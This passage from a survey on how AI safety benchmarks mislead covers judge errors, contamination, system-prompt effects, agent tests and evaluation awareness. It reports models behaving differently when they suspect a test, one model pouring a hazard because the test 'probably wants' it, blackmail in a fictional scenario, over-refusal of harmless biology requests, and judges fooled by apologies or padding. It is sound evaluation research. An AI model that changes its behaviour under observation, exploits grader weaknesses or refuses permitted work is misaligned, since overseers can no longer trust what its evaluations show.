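The first term of the Brier score measures calibration, while the second depends only on accuracy. If Alder's model is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence, it is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.24. If Birch's model is right 90% of the time but always reports 100% confidence, it is overconfident, yet it gets the better score of 0.10. Among chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with only 20.1% for a calibration measure that leaves out the second term.

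One reply is that some kinds of safety depend on ability. A medical chatbot that knows more will give fewer dangerous wrong answers, and its users benefit whether the improvement came from safety work or from a bigger model. Ren and colleagues accept that greater ability can make models more truthful and less prone to accidents. They object to developers claiming such gains as safety achievements, and to safety researchers spending time on problems that larger models would solve anyway.

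A high TruthfulQA score is useful to a buyer who only wants accurate answers, but it doesn't show that a model will avoid deliberate lies or refuse to help with a crime. Overall risk may even increase with ability. Safety scores on WMDP had a strong negative correlation with capability because the more capable models knew more about biological hazards.

A low correlation with ability doesn't prove that a test is good either, since the test may measure something unrelated to both ability and safety. Researchers also can't reliably predict the correlation from a benchmark's subject. In this study, scores on a test of moral knowledge correlated closely with ability and scores on tests of behaviour did not, but Ren and colleagues warn against relying on that distinction without measuring the correlation.

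A later result fits the pattern. *PropensityBench* found a correlation of only about 0.10 between models' safety and their ratings on LMArena, a public site where people vote for the better of two answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the highest-rated models, was among the most likely to take dangerous actions, while Claude 4 Sonnet was less likely to do so than most of the models rated above it.

### An audit of safety tests for AI agents

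Newer safety tests often cover agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), Wang, Han and colleagues examined four of these tests using up to 22 models from nine developers, all released in 2024 or 2025. In R-Judge, a model reads 571 records of what an agent did and judges whether each one is unsafe. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test resistance to prompt injection, and AgentHarm tests whether an agent will carry out harmful tasks. Only five models have AgentDojo results, but 18 have results on all three other tests.

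R-Judge's main score is F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the model's "unsafe" verdicts that are correct, and recall is the share of unsafe records that it catches:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Consider a program that answers "unsafe" every time without reading anything. It catches every unsafe record, so its recall is 1. Its precision equals the share of records that are unsafe, π, which is 301/571 or 0.527. Its score is therefore

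F1 = 2π / (1 + π) = 1.054 / 1.527 = 0.690.

A program that labels every record unsafe would be useless as a monitor for a real agent because it would raise an alarm at every action. Yet five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower than this program, between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some extent. OpenAI's o3-mini correctly recognised 97% of the harmless records but scored only 0.702 because it was worse at recognising the unsafe ones. The program's score also depends on the mix of records, and would be 0.89 if 80% of them were unsafe. Balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on safe and unsafe records, gives the program 0.5, the same as guessing.

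The choice of score also affects whether R-Judge looks like a test of ability. When models' answers were scored by F1, the scores had a correlation of +0.76 (on a scale from −1 to +1) with results on MMLU, a general knowledge test. When the same answers were scored by the share of harmless records that a model recognised as harmless, the correlation was only +0.16.

The benchmarks also ranked the models in very different orders. Scores in the table below run from 0 to 1, and a higher score means a safer result.

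| Model | R-Judge: harmless records recognised | InjecAgent: attacks resisted | AgentHarm: harmful work not completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Mistral-Large | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.24 |

Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models, but the worst score for recognising harmless records and the second-worst on InjecAgent. Its AgentHarm result may partly reflect a lack of ability, because the score depends on how much of each harmful task the agent completed. An agent that tries and fails therefore looks as safe as one that refuses, and a more capable model with the same willingness to do harm would get a worse score. On TruthfulQA, by contrast, greater ability improves the score.

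Llama-3.1-8B's InjecAgent result is also uncertain, because the model gave a valid answer on only 116 of 300 items. Its score of 0.32 covers only those items. Counting every invalid answer as safe would raise the score to 0.74, and counting every one as a successful attack would lower it to 0.12. More capable models tended to give more valid answers, so differences in resistance to attack are hard to separate from differences in basic competence.

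Wang and colleagues conclude that a developer cannot substitute one benchmark score for another, or treat any of them as a measure of an agent's safety in general. They don't conclude that the benchmarks are invalid, since recognising danger in a record is a different skill from refusing a harmful task. Tests of similar behaviour agreed better. AgentHarm and a jailbreak test that used StrongREJECT's forbidden requests both measure compliance with harmful requests, and their scores had a correlation of +0.72 after adjusting for general ability. The estimate comes from 19 models, and its margin of error runs from +0.17 to +0.97.

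Patterns in such small groups can easily arise by chance. Across seven models, the researchers saw what looked like a trade-off between recognising harmless records and refusing harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64, but across 18 models the correlation was +0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. Anyone looking for patterns among seven developers' flagship models, as in Stanford's table, faces the same risk.

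The audit has this weakness too. The researchers ran each model once per benchmark, planned later stages after seeing earlier results, and describe the analysis as exploratory. In one test, models could blackmail someone or leak information in a fictional scenario. More capable models tended to do worse on it, but the correlation weakened from −0.44 in the original group of 21 models to −0.16 in a larger group of 40. The F1 result is more secure because it follows from arithmetic and does not depend on which models the researchers chose.

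### Questions that models have already seen

Even a well-written question can become a poor test if it appears in a model's training data, a problem called contamination. According to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026), copies of a new benchmark soon appear in code repositories, discussion forums and other datasets. A developer that excludes the original from its training data may therefore still collect a copy. Questions with restricted access can also leak indirectly, for example when one model is trained on the output of another that was exposed to them. *Gate AI* (2026), an evaluation of security tools for AI systems, argues that well-known collections of prompt injections are "almost certainly" in the training data of modern attack detectors, but has no measurement to support this.

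Researchers also deliberately train models on safety prompts. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) used 400 prompts from WildJailbreak, a public collection of harmful requests, in one stage of training and 800 in another. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) used 2,000 WildJailbreak prompts to test models. Neither choice is wrong in itself, since training on harmful requests is one way to teach models to refuse them. But if someone tested the earlier study's model on those 2,000 prompts, a good result would partly reflect training on the same style of prompt, even if the two sets had no prompts in common.

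Training on a test's questions can make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is, depending on the test. The model looks safer if it was trained to refuse the test prompts. Memorising the answers to WMDP makes it look more dangerous, because it may then answer correctly without the underlying knowledge of biology.

The most direct way to detect contamination is to search the training data for the test questions. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* recounts that a 2020 search of GPT-3's training data flagged more than 90% of the examples in some benchmarks. Outsiders usually can't run such a search because they don't have the data. A search for exact matches also misses close copies. *HARC* (2026), which proposes a safety training method, reports that one of its training sets covered the same topics as its test prompts but contained no identical prompts. This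 rules out word-for-word memorisation, but the model may still have been trained on very similar requests.

A tester who doesn't have the training data can compare a model's results on the published questions with its results on a second set of new or reworded ones. Much worse results on the second set suggest the model had learned the published questions, although the second set may simply be harder.

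Reworded questions can also replace the published ones. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks. It graded responses to the published items but left those results out of the totals because of possible contamination. The totals come from versions with different wording, tone or framing, and from simulated work situations that contain the same harmful request.

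This approach makes memorised answers less useful, but it can change what a question tests. A human reader compared a sample of the new versions with the originals and judged that 83% preserved the original harm. The share was lowest for questions about manipulation. Trying to fix contamination can therefore introduce the kind of fault that Chouldechova and colleagues found in the political requests.

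Another option is to keep replacing the questions. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, mentions LiveBench, an ability benchmark that draws on recent sources so that models are less likely to have seen its material. But scores from different dates then come from different questions. If Alder was tested in March and Birch in September, someone would have to rerun both models on the same version to compare them.

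Private questions don't need replacing as often, but outsiders cannot check them for faults. Chouldechova and colleagues found the harmless requests only because Chu and colleagues had published all 160. Private questions also don't stay completely secret when the model being tested runs only on its developer's servers, because the tester has to send the questions there and the developer could record them.

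## What exactly is tested: the model, its settings and its safeguards

Two companies can run the same well-written questions and still publish scores that aren't comparable, because a model's name does not identify the exact system tested. Suppose the company Birch has a model called Birch 3. Its engineers have an early version that attempts almost any request because it has not had safety training. The released version has had that training, and outside programmers can send it requests from their own software through an API (application programming interface). Birch can also add filters that block some requests and answers. Its consumer app adds a system prompt that users cannot see and lets the model search the web. Birch could truthfully publish a score from any of these four systems as the score of Birch 3.

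A benchmark score may not show whether a filter blocked a request or the model declined it. *UniSAFE* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both text and images, distinguishes system-level refusals, where the user gets an error message or nothing at all, from model-level refusals, where the model writes that it cannot help. In the study, leading commercial systems had working protections, but none of the open-source models showed signs of a functioning filter. A ranking that mixes the two groups compares products that include safeguards with models alone, so AILuminate, a shared industry benchmark, grades systems with and without filters separately.

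### Results before and after safeguards

Testing a model without safeguards shows how much harm it could help with if every protection failed, while testing it with safeguards shows how often they fail. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, argue in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* that companies should publish both results.

They argue that either result can mislead on its own. A model may look safe only because it has little knowledge, and its safeguards may then be too weak for a more capable successor. A model that refuses nearly every dangerous request may still be very dangerous once someone finds a new jailbreak, retrains it to comply, or steals a copy made before its safety training.

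FAR.AI's case study, published in July 2025, tested four models from 2024. The researchers first measured the models' dangerous knowledge with the chemistry questions from WMDP. They then rewrote those questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might send, and counted how often each model complied.

| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests answered |
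|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | below 15% |

Readers need both columns to see that GPT-4o combined high knowledge with frequent compliance. If they compare only knowledge, GPT-4o and o1 look equally dangerous. Comparing only refusals makes o1 look like Gemini 1.5 Pro, although o1 would be more useful to an attacker who got past its safeguards.

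The case study is more useful as an illustration of the method than as a measurement of the models. FAR.AI had no access to versions without safeguards, so for the first column it tested the released models on questions mild enough not to trigger refusals. The true figures without safeguards could be higher, or they could be lower if the chemistry questions give away their answers, as some of WMDP's biology questions do. Bowen and colleagues sorted the models using thresholds of 60% knowledge and 20% compliance, which they call arbitrary.

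Their survey of company practice is also out of date. They found that OpenAI had published results from both before and after safeguards for o1, while Anthropic had published only results before safeguards and Google only results after them. Anthropic and xAI now report some tests without safeguards alongside tests of refusals. But a reader can combine two results as FAR.AI did only if both cover the same danger. A card may instead report a test of biology knowledge without safeguards alongside refusals over a mixture of subjects.

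### How much the settings matter

A system prompt can raise a safety score in two ways. It may help the model tell harmful requests from harmless ones, or it may make the model refuse more of everything. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separated the two with signal detection theory, a method that psychologists use to study how people make yes-or-no judgments. If *H* is the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and *F* is the share of harmless requests that it refuses, then

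*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)].

The function *z* converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher *d′* means the model separates harmful from harmless requests better, and a lower *c* means it refuses more readily.

The study tested 13 models with eight types of system prompt, each at three levels of clarity, and kept the requests the same. Average *c* was 0.55 with prompts that told the model to answer directly and 0.30 with prompts that told it to refuse unsafe requests, and it was lower with the refusal prompts for all 13 models. Differences in *d′* were smaller and less consistent. Clearer instructions also lowered *c* without reliably changing *d′*.

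For a model with a *d′* of 2.4 under both prompts, lowering *c* from 0.55 to 0.30 would raise refusals of harmful requests from 74% to 82% and refusals of harmless ones from 4% to 7%. A company that published only the refusal rates for harmful requests would appear to have made a safer model.

A result in *PsychoSafe* (2026) shows the same pattern. Adding a safety prompt, without further training, raised a model's refusal rate from 59.0% to 78.5% on harmful requests and from 13.2% to 24.0% on harmless ones. By the formulas above, *d′* rose only from about 1.34 to 1.50, while *c* fell from 0.44 to −0.04, so most of the apparent gain in safety came from a greater readiness to refuse.

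*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested attacks in which the harm becomes clear only when a model combines separate pieces of information. An instruction to consider the harm of the combined information made all three models tested substantially safer, but its effect on harmless requests varied.

Gupta and Tanwisuth tested the newest models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on only 28 to 30 requests each, so their evidence on those models is limited. A human reader agreed with the automated judge's final labels on only 72 of 105 answers. The differences between models were much larger than the differences between prompts, so system prompts matter most when two models' scores are close. *RefusalBench* (2026) found that, under a single neutral system prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 78.3% of harmless requests about biological research and Mistral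 Large 3 refused 0.9%.

Sampling temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, five times at each of four temperatures. The verdict changed between runs on an average of 7.8% of the requests at a temperature of 0 and 19.4% at 1.0. A temperature of 0 should in principle give the same answer every time, and Larsen attributes the remaining changes to small differences in hardware arithmetic and to inconsistent judging.

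The models' overall compliance rate was lowest at the highest temperature, at 3.0%, perhaps because some answers had become incoherent. Temperature affected verdicts on individual requests more than the overall score. Verdicts on copyright requests were the least stable, so a benchmark with many of them would give noisier results. The models Larsen tested are much smaller than the companies' flagships, which may be more consistent.

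Language probably also affects scores, but comparing Anthropic's English scores for Claude Opus 4.1 with its scores for Claude Fable 5.1 in seven languages cannot show how much, because more than the language changed. To isolate the effect, a company would need to give the same model faithful translations of the same requests and publish a score for each language.

### One model in an app and through an API

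Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, measured the effects of the interface and of web search, one of the tools that developers attach to a model. They tested GPT-5.3 Instant, then the default model for people using ChatGPT without logging in, on the ChatGPT website and through OpenAI's API, with search on and off. They used 401 multiple-choice questions, 198 from BBQ, the test of social bias, and 203 from SafetyBench, which covers seven safety-related subjects. They ran each question three times in each of the four conditions and collected 4,812 answers within a week.

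The last three columns below show how often two answers to the same question chose different options.

| Test | Accuracy, API | Accuracy, website | Two API answers differ | Two website answers differ | API and website answers differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ, search off | 81.9% | 79.1% | 8.9% | 10.0% | 13.0% |
| BBQ, search on | 77.8% | 75.9% | 12.8% | 14.3% | 16.3% |
| SafetyBench, search off | 88.5% | 85.9% | 4.3% | 8.2% | 10.3% |
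| SafetyBench, search on | 80.6% | 84.4% | 8.7% | 5.9% | 11.3% |

On BBQ with search on, the two interfaces had nearly the same accuracy, and the difference was not statistically significant. Yet they chose different options in 16.3% of pairs. Two systems can each get about 77 of 100 questions right but miss different ones, which can't be seen from their average accuracy.

However, much of the disagreement was ordinary variation between runs. Even when both answers came from the website, 14.3% of pairs differed. In each row, the disagreement between interfaces was two or three percentage points higher than the disagreement within the less consistent interface. The interface had a real effect, but someone who compared a single run from each would overestimate it.

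Turning on search lowered accuracy in every case, including by nearly eight points on SafetyBench through the API. On that test, the API was more accurate than the website with search off but less accurate with search on. A claim that one interface is safer would therefore depend on the search setting, which a published score may not mention.

The answers also differed in ways that accuracy does not measure. With search off, 39.1% of SafetyBench answers through the API gave only the chosen option, compared with 1.5% on the website. Explanations from the two interfaces had an average similarity in meaning of 0.63 out of a maximum of 1, while repeated explanations from the same interface averaged 0.80 for the API and 0.86 for the website. When the model searched the web, only about 4% of the pages it cited for a question appeared in both interfaces' answers. Someone who relies on the explanation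 or wants to check the sources would notice these differences even when both answers were correct.

Some of the paper's conclusions go too far. With search off, the website answered 85.9% of SafetyBench questions correctly and the API 88.5%. Encarnación and colleagues write that the website was about half as likely as the API to answer a question correctly, but that figure is a ratio of odds, not of probabilities. They also call a guardrail "functionally useless" if a user can get past it by asking again. But the model declined to answer only six times in the experiment, on four questions about social groups, which is too little evidence to judge how reliably it refuses dangerous requests.

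The experiment covers one model. The researchers left each interface at its default settings, so they cannot say how much of the difference came from the hidden system prompt, the temperature or anything else OpenAI does on its website. The result is still useful to buyers because most people use the default settings.

### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. This recognition may change the model's behaviour, so equal scores can be misleading even when all the settings match. Suppose Alder's and Birch's models each give harmful answers to 2% of test requests. Alder's model recognises 80% of the requests as tests and gives no harmful answers to those, but it gives harmful answers to 10% of the rest. Birch's model never recognises a test. If neither model mistakes ordinary use for a test, and users send similar requests, Alder's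 model will give harmful answers five times as often as Birch's.

Models can often recognise a test when asked to. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 records of conversations and computer tasks, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which was which. They scored each model by AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The scores ran from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.87 and GPT-5.4 0.83. All are older than their developers' current flagships, and within each company the newest model in the study scored highest.

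These gaps between developers are small compared with the errors the method can introduce. A set of questions chosen to suit one model could lower another's score by up to 0.08, which is more than the gap between Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Li and colleagues therefore chose the questions separately for each model. They also found that records of real use looked more genuine to every model when Claude models had written them, so the choice of records can change the ranking. A model that can recognise a test when asked may not otherwise consider whether it is being tested.

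Other researchers count how often a model mentions a test, unprompted, in its written reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) found rates below 5% in every condition for 11 of 15 models, with higher rates for Kimi K2.6 and Inkling. Rates vary with the kind of test. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced awareness of being tested in 10–15% of behavioural audits, compared with 1–3% for earlier models.

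The number of turns may matter too. *SayDo* (2026) tested models on hazardous tasks, both in single exchanges and in episodes where they controlled a simulated robot and saw the result of each action before taking the next. Where their reasoning was visible, models seemed to suspect they were being tested in 19% of the single exchanges and 6% of the robot episodes.

Most of those cases came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, but this does not show that it notices tests more often than its rivals do. The summaries of Claude Fable 5.2's reasoning contained no such suspicion, but a summary can leave out remarks that appear in the full reasoning. OpenAI's models rarely returned any reasoning. *Value Leakage* (2026) compared full reasoning records with summaries for Claude Opus 4.8 and found clear awareness of being tested in 5.1% of the full records and 2.6% of the summaries. Differences between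 developers on this measure therefore partly reflect how much reasoning they reveal.

Even a model's full reasoning may not show that it has recognized a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for signs of this awareness in the internal activity of six open models. In every model they found a pattern that distinguished test prompts from real conversations better than chance, but at least 93.9% of each model's responses to test prompts contained no sign of awareness. The pattern was little better than a random one at predicting which responses would mention a test. The models may notice tests without saying so, or the pattern may partly reflect differences in style between benchmark questions and ordinary chats.

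Reasoning effort can affect how often a model notices a test without saying so. *measuring non verbalised eval awareness by implanting eval*, another LessWrong post, used models trained to add a certain kind of note to computer code during tests, so the notes revealed awareness even if the model did not mention it. By default, the models nearly always mentioned the test as well. When told to answer immediately without reasoning, they could add the notes without mentioning the test. A low rate of voiced awareness is therefore weak evidence that a model was unaware of being tested if it ran with little or no reasoning.

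Whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is harder to establish. A study by the company Goodfire and the UK's AI Security Institute found that open models voiced awareness of being tested in about 3% to 6% of runs, and refused harmful requests 3 to 18 percentage points more often in those runs. But the requests that make a model suspect a test may also be the ones it would refuse anyway. The LessWrong post *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3*, which reports these figures, compared runs of the same question to remove this problem, and found that the effect varied widely during training.

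Experiments that alter a model's internal activity give more direct evidence. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes one from Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic suppressed internal features associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests much less and misbehaved more, which we would expect if awareness of being tested had been improving its behaviour. However, suppressing the features may also have affected the model in other ways.

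Awareness of being tested does not always make a model look safer. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* notes that a model may comply more readily with a harmful request if it thinks there are no real consequences. The effect can depend on what the model thinks the test is for. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, Qwen3-32B complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it thought the user was testing its ability to follow instructions than when it thought the user was testing its limits. In one episode of the *SayDo* benchmark, a model reasoned that refusing might be correct, then decided that the test "probably wants the pour done" and poured. Across the benchmark, though, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it suspected a test and 39% of the other episodes.

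The figures from Goodfire and the AI Security Institute allow a rough estimate of the effect. If models voice awareness of being tested in 6% of runs, and that awareness raises refusals in those runs by 18 points, the overall refusal rate rises by about 1.1 points. That would hardly matter when comparing refusal rates of 60% and 90%. But if two companies both report 98%, 1.1 points would equal about half of the failures each recorded. The estimate may be too high because it assumes that awareness caused the whole difference, or too low because it leaves out any awareness that the models did not voice.

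## How answers are graded and failures counted

After a system answers the test requests, a judge decides which answers are unsafe, and the tester turns those verdicts into one percentage. The choices made at either step can change which system looks safer. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a study of one jailbreak method on two Anthropic models. With a judge that followed fixed rules, the attack success rate was 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a ChatGPT model as the judge, it was 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

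### Keyword rules, classifiers, language models and people

The simplest judge is a keyword rule, which searches an answer for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts any answer without one as harmful. It costs little to run and always grades the same text the same way. But it counts a confused or evasive answer as harmful if the answer contains no refusal phrase, and it can miss a harmful answer that opens with an apology.

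A trained classifier is a model that has learned from labelled examples how to sort answers. Two common ones are Meta's Llama Guard and the classifier that comes with HarmBench. Classifiers can misgrade answers unlike their training examples. A language-model judge is a general chatbot given the answer and written grading instructions. It can apply a more detailed standard, but its built-in standard of safety may also affect the grades. Researchers usually check all these judges against human graders, who are slow and expensive and do not always agree.

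*What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) ran eight judges on the same 1,040 answers from two Llama models under attack. People had labelled 48 of the answers (4.6%) as harmful. The judges' measured rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. The table shows the errors of four judges, and the last column is calculated from the counts.

| Judge | Harmful answers missed (of 48) | Safe answers flagged (of 992) | Measured rate |
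|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rule | 7 | 27 | 6.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 6.3% |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 3.2% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 35 | 45 | 5.6% |

OpenAI's moderation tool found only 13 of the 48 harmful answers, but it came within about one percentage point of the human figure because its misses and false flags nearly cancelled out. Its verdicts were 92% accurate because most of the answers were easy to recognise as safe. A judge that labelled every answer safe would have been 95% accurate. The eight judges agreed on 928 answers and disagreed on 112, which included 39 of the 48 harmful ones, so the score depends largely on the answers that are hardest to grade.

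Some judges give a grade instead of a yes or no, so the tester has to choose which grades count as failures. One judge in the study graded harm from 1 to 5. The attack success rate was 4.6% when grades of 3 and above counted, and 1.3% when only 5s did. Graded scales can also be less dependable. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), a set of stress tests for judges, found that models with stable yes-or-no safety verdicts were much less stable when assigning grades on a different task.

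Human labels depend on a definition too. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) lists four things that a jailbreak's "success" might mean: the answer breaks a policy, the system does not refuse, the answer gives useful help towards a prohibited goal, or someone shows that the harmful task was completed. Instructions that would not work in practice count as a failure of the system's safeguards under some of these definitions but not others. For harassment, by contrast, the text itself may be the harm, whether or not it is accurate.

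### How judge errors change the score

Suppose a share α of a system's answers is truly harmful. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful answers that it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of safe answers that it flags by mistake. The correctly flagged answers make up TPR × α of the total, and the wrongly flagged ones make up FPR × (1 − α). On average, then,

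measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show that two equally unsafe systems can get different scores from the same judge. Suppose Alder's and Birch's systems each give 50 harmful and 50 safe answers. On Alder's answers, the judge has a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16, so it flags 38 harmful answers and 8 safe ones, for a measured rate of 46%. On Birch's answers, it has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30, so it flags 45 harmful answers and 15 safe ones, for a measured rate of 60%. A company could truthfully report that the judge is 80% accurate on both systems, even though the judge's errors produce the entire 14-point gap.

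Published failure rates are often much lower than 50%, and at low rates, wrongly flagging safe answers distorts the result more than missing harmful ones. Suppose 2% of a system's answers are harmful and the judge catches 90% of them. If the judge also wrongly flags 0.5% of safe answers, the measured failure rate is 2.3%. If it wrongly flags 3%, the measured rate is 4.7%. Catching only 76% of harmful answers instead of 90% would change the result by only about 0.3 percentage points. Two companies with equally safe systems could therefore report that about 98% and 95% of answers are safe because the judge wrongly flags slightly more of one system's safe answers.

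Judges make different errors on different systems. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a report that a rule-based judge and a GPT-4 judge both often mistook Claude 2.1's particular way of responding safely for harm, which rarely happened with other models. In *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of jailbreaks that run over several messages, a GPT judge agreed with people especially poorly on answers from DeepSeek and Qwen3 models. When the researchers tried two newer judges on those models, the attack success rates differed by about 30%.

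A judge's error rates also depend on which answers it grades. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested four classifiers on 100 answers, half of them harmful. The HarmBench classifier wrongly flagged 22% of the safe answers and missed 12% of the harmful ones. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, it wrongly flagged 0.6% of the safe answers and missed 44% of the harmful ones. Each study had only about 50 harmful answers, but these gaps are too large to be chance. A company therefore cannot assume that a judge's published error rates apply to its own model.

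### How well judges grade safety

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports the most pessimistic result. It compared the verdicts of four widely used safety judges with 6,642 human labels of answers to HarmBench requests. The researchers attacked four open models in five ways. On a set balanced between harmful and harmless answers, the judges were right only slightly more often than chance. On answers to unmodified requests, the HarmBench classifier's accuracy ranged from 45% for a Llama model to 58% for a Gemma model.

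The result applies only to difficult answers. To save money, the researchers had people label only the answers that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful. This left out the plain refusals that any judge can recognise, so the judges would have done much better on the full set of answers. The finding is still a serious problem for attack success rates, because they count flagged answers.

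A judge's verdict can also depend on how an answer is written. Eiras and colleagues had a model rewrite answers as stories while keeping their content. People gave the rewritten answers the same labels as the originals, but the share of harmful answers that the HarmBench classifier missed rose from 12% to 36%. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, showed 11 language-model judges two copies of the same answer, one of which began with an apology and a claim that the chatbot could not respond. GPT-4 Turbo almost always called the apologetic copy safer. When the judges compared answers from two different models, adding the apology to one model's answers changed its win rate by up to 15 percentage points.

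Those judges are now old, and comparing two answers is a different task from grading one. But the same weakness in a grader could favour a developer whose model apologises before it complies.

The effect of an answer's length depends on what makes it longer. When Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant made answers wordier without changing their meaning, win rates moved by less than 2.5 points. Eiras and colleagues added a long harmless passage after each answer. WildGuard, the most accurate of their four classifiers on the original answers, then missed every harmful answer. The HarmBench classifier's miss rate doubled to 24%, and rose to 94% with the longest additions. But ShieldGemma, another classifier, missed fewer harmful answers than before.

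These additions were a deliberate attack on the judge, but ordinary answers may also mislead it, though less severely. HarmBench found that attack success rates fell as models wrote longer answers. Chouldechova and colleagues suspect judge error, because extra text at the end of a harmful answer does not normally make it harmless. If they are right, a model that follows harmful instructions with paragraphs of general advice could look safer than one that stops sooner.

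Giving the judge a precise definition of harm may not solve these problems. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 13 judges would follow a definition that differed from the usual one, for example by making neutral information about a sensitive subject unsafe. The judges mostly kept to their default standard of safety. They were better at using new facts. Explaining recent slang or events improved their results by about 10% on average for English requests that mentioned them. So if Alder and Birch have different rules on sexual content, for example, giving the same judge each company's rules may not produce a score that reflects either.

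Judges also agree more on some subjects than others. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six language models judge the same answers to two groups of requests. The first group concerned violence, crime and similar subjects. The second asked for advice in regulated fields such as finance, or for automated decisions about people. The judges' verdicts on whether English answers were safe matched 92% of the time for the first group and 74% for the second.

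Such percentages can mislead because judges who nearly always say "safe" will often agree by chance. If two judges each call a random 95% of answers safe, they will agree on about 90% of them without any shared standard. Researchers therefore use measures such as Cohen's kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Vishnubhotla and colleagues used a related measure, Krippendorff's alpha. It was 0.60 for violence and similar subjects but −0.04 for advice and decisions, so on those the judges had no common standard of safety at all. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that a chatbot should not give it, while other judges accepted it. The study had no human labels, so it cannot show which judge was right.

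Translating an answer can also change its grade. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Flash rated an English answer safe but rated its Hindi translation unsafe for lacking warnings, although the English answer lacked them too. A developer's scores may therefore differ between languages even if its model behaves the same way in each.

### Whether judges favour their own family

If a company uses one of its own models as a judge, the judge may prefer answers from related models. This is hard to measure because the related models may simply give better answers. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) addressed this by comparing how different judges rated the same answers. Four families of open models (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) each judged pairs of answers from all four. Qwen's judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% of the available support, while the other three judges gave those same answers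 an average of 54.4%. All four families favored their own answers in this way, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points.

Familiarity may explain much of the judges' preference for text from their own model family. They found this text easier to predict, and accounting for that reduced the estimated preference by 61%. Controlling for human opinions of quality did not reduce it, but those opinions were a rough guide, since the two people whose labels the researchers used agreed on only 266 of 400 pairs. *Play Favorites* (2025) also found that GPT and Claude judges tended to give higher scores to models from their own families.

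Awuni and colleagues used general requests, and studies of safety grading have not found the same pattern. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, graded answers with several leading models and found no strong tendency for a judge to report fewer failures in models from its own family. *MHSafeEval* (2026) compared a GPT judge with a Gemini judge on simulated mental-health counselling and also found no sign of family bias, but it looked at how often the two judges agreed, which is a weak test for such bias. For the two counsellor models with the most data, the judges agreed on whether a reply was harmful only about 60% of the time. On present evidence, the standard a judge applies is a better established source of error in safety scores than family bias.

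### One attempt or many

Even with a perfect judge, the failure rate depends on how many attempts the tester makes. Let *p* be the chance that a system gives a harmful answer to a request on one attempt. The chance of a safe answer is 1 − *p*, and if attempts are independent, the chance that all *K* answers are safe is (1 − *p*)^*K*. The chance of at least one harmful answer is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*.

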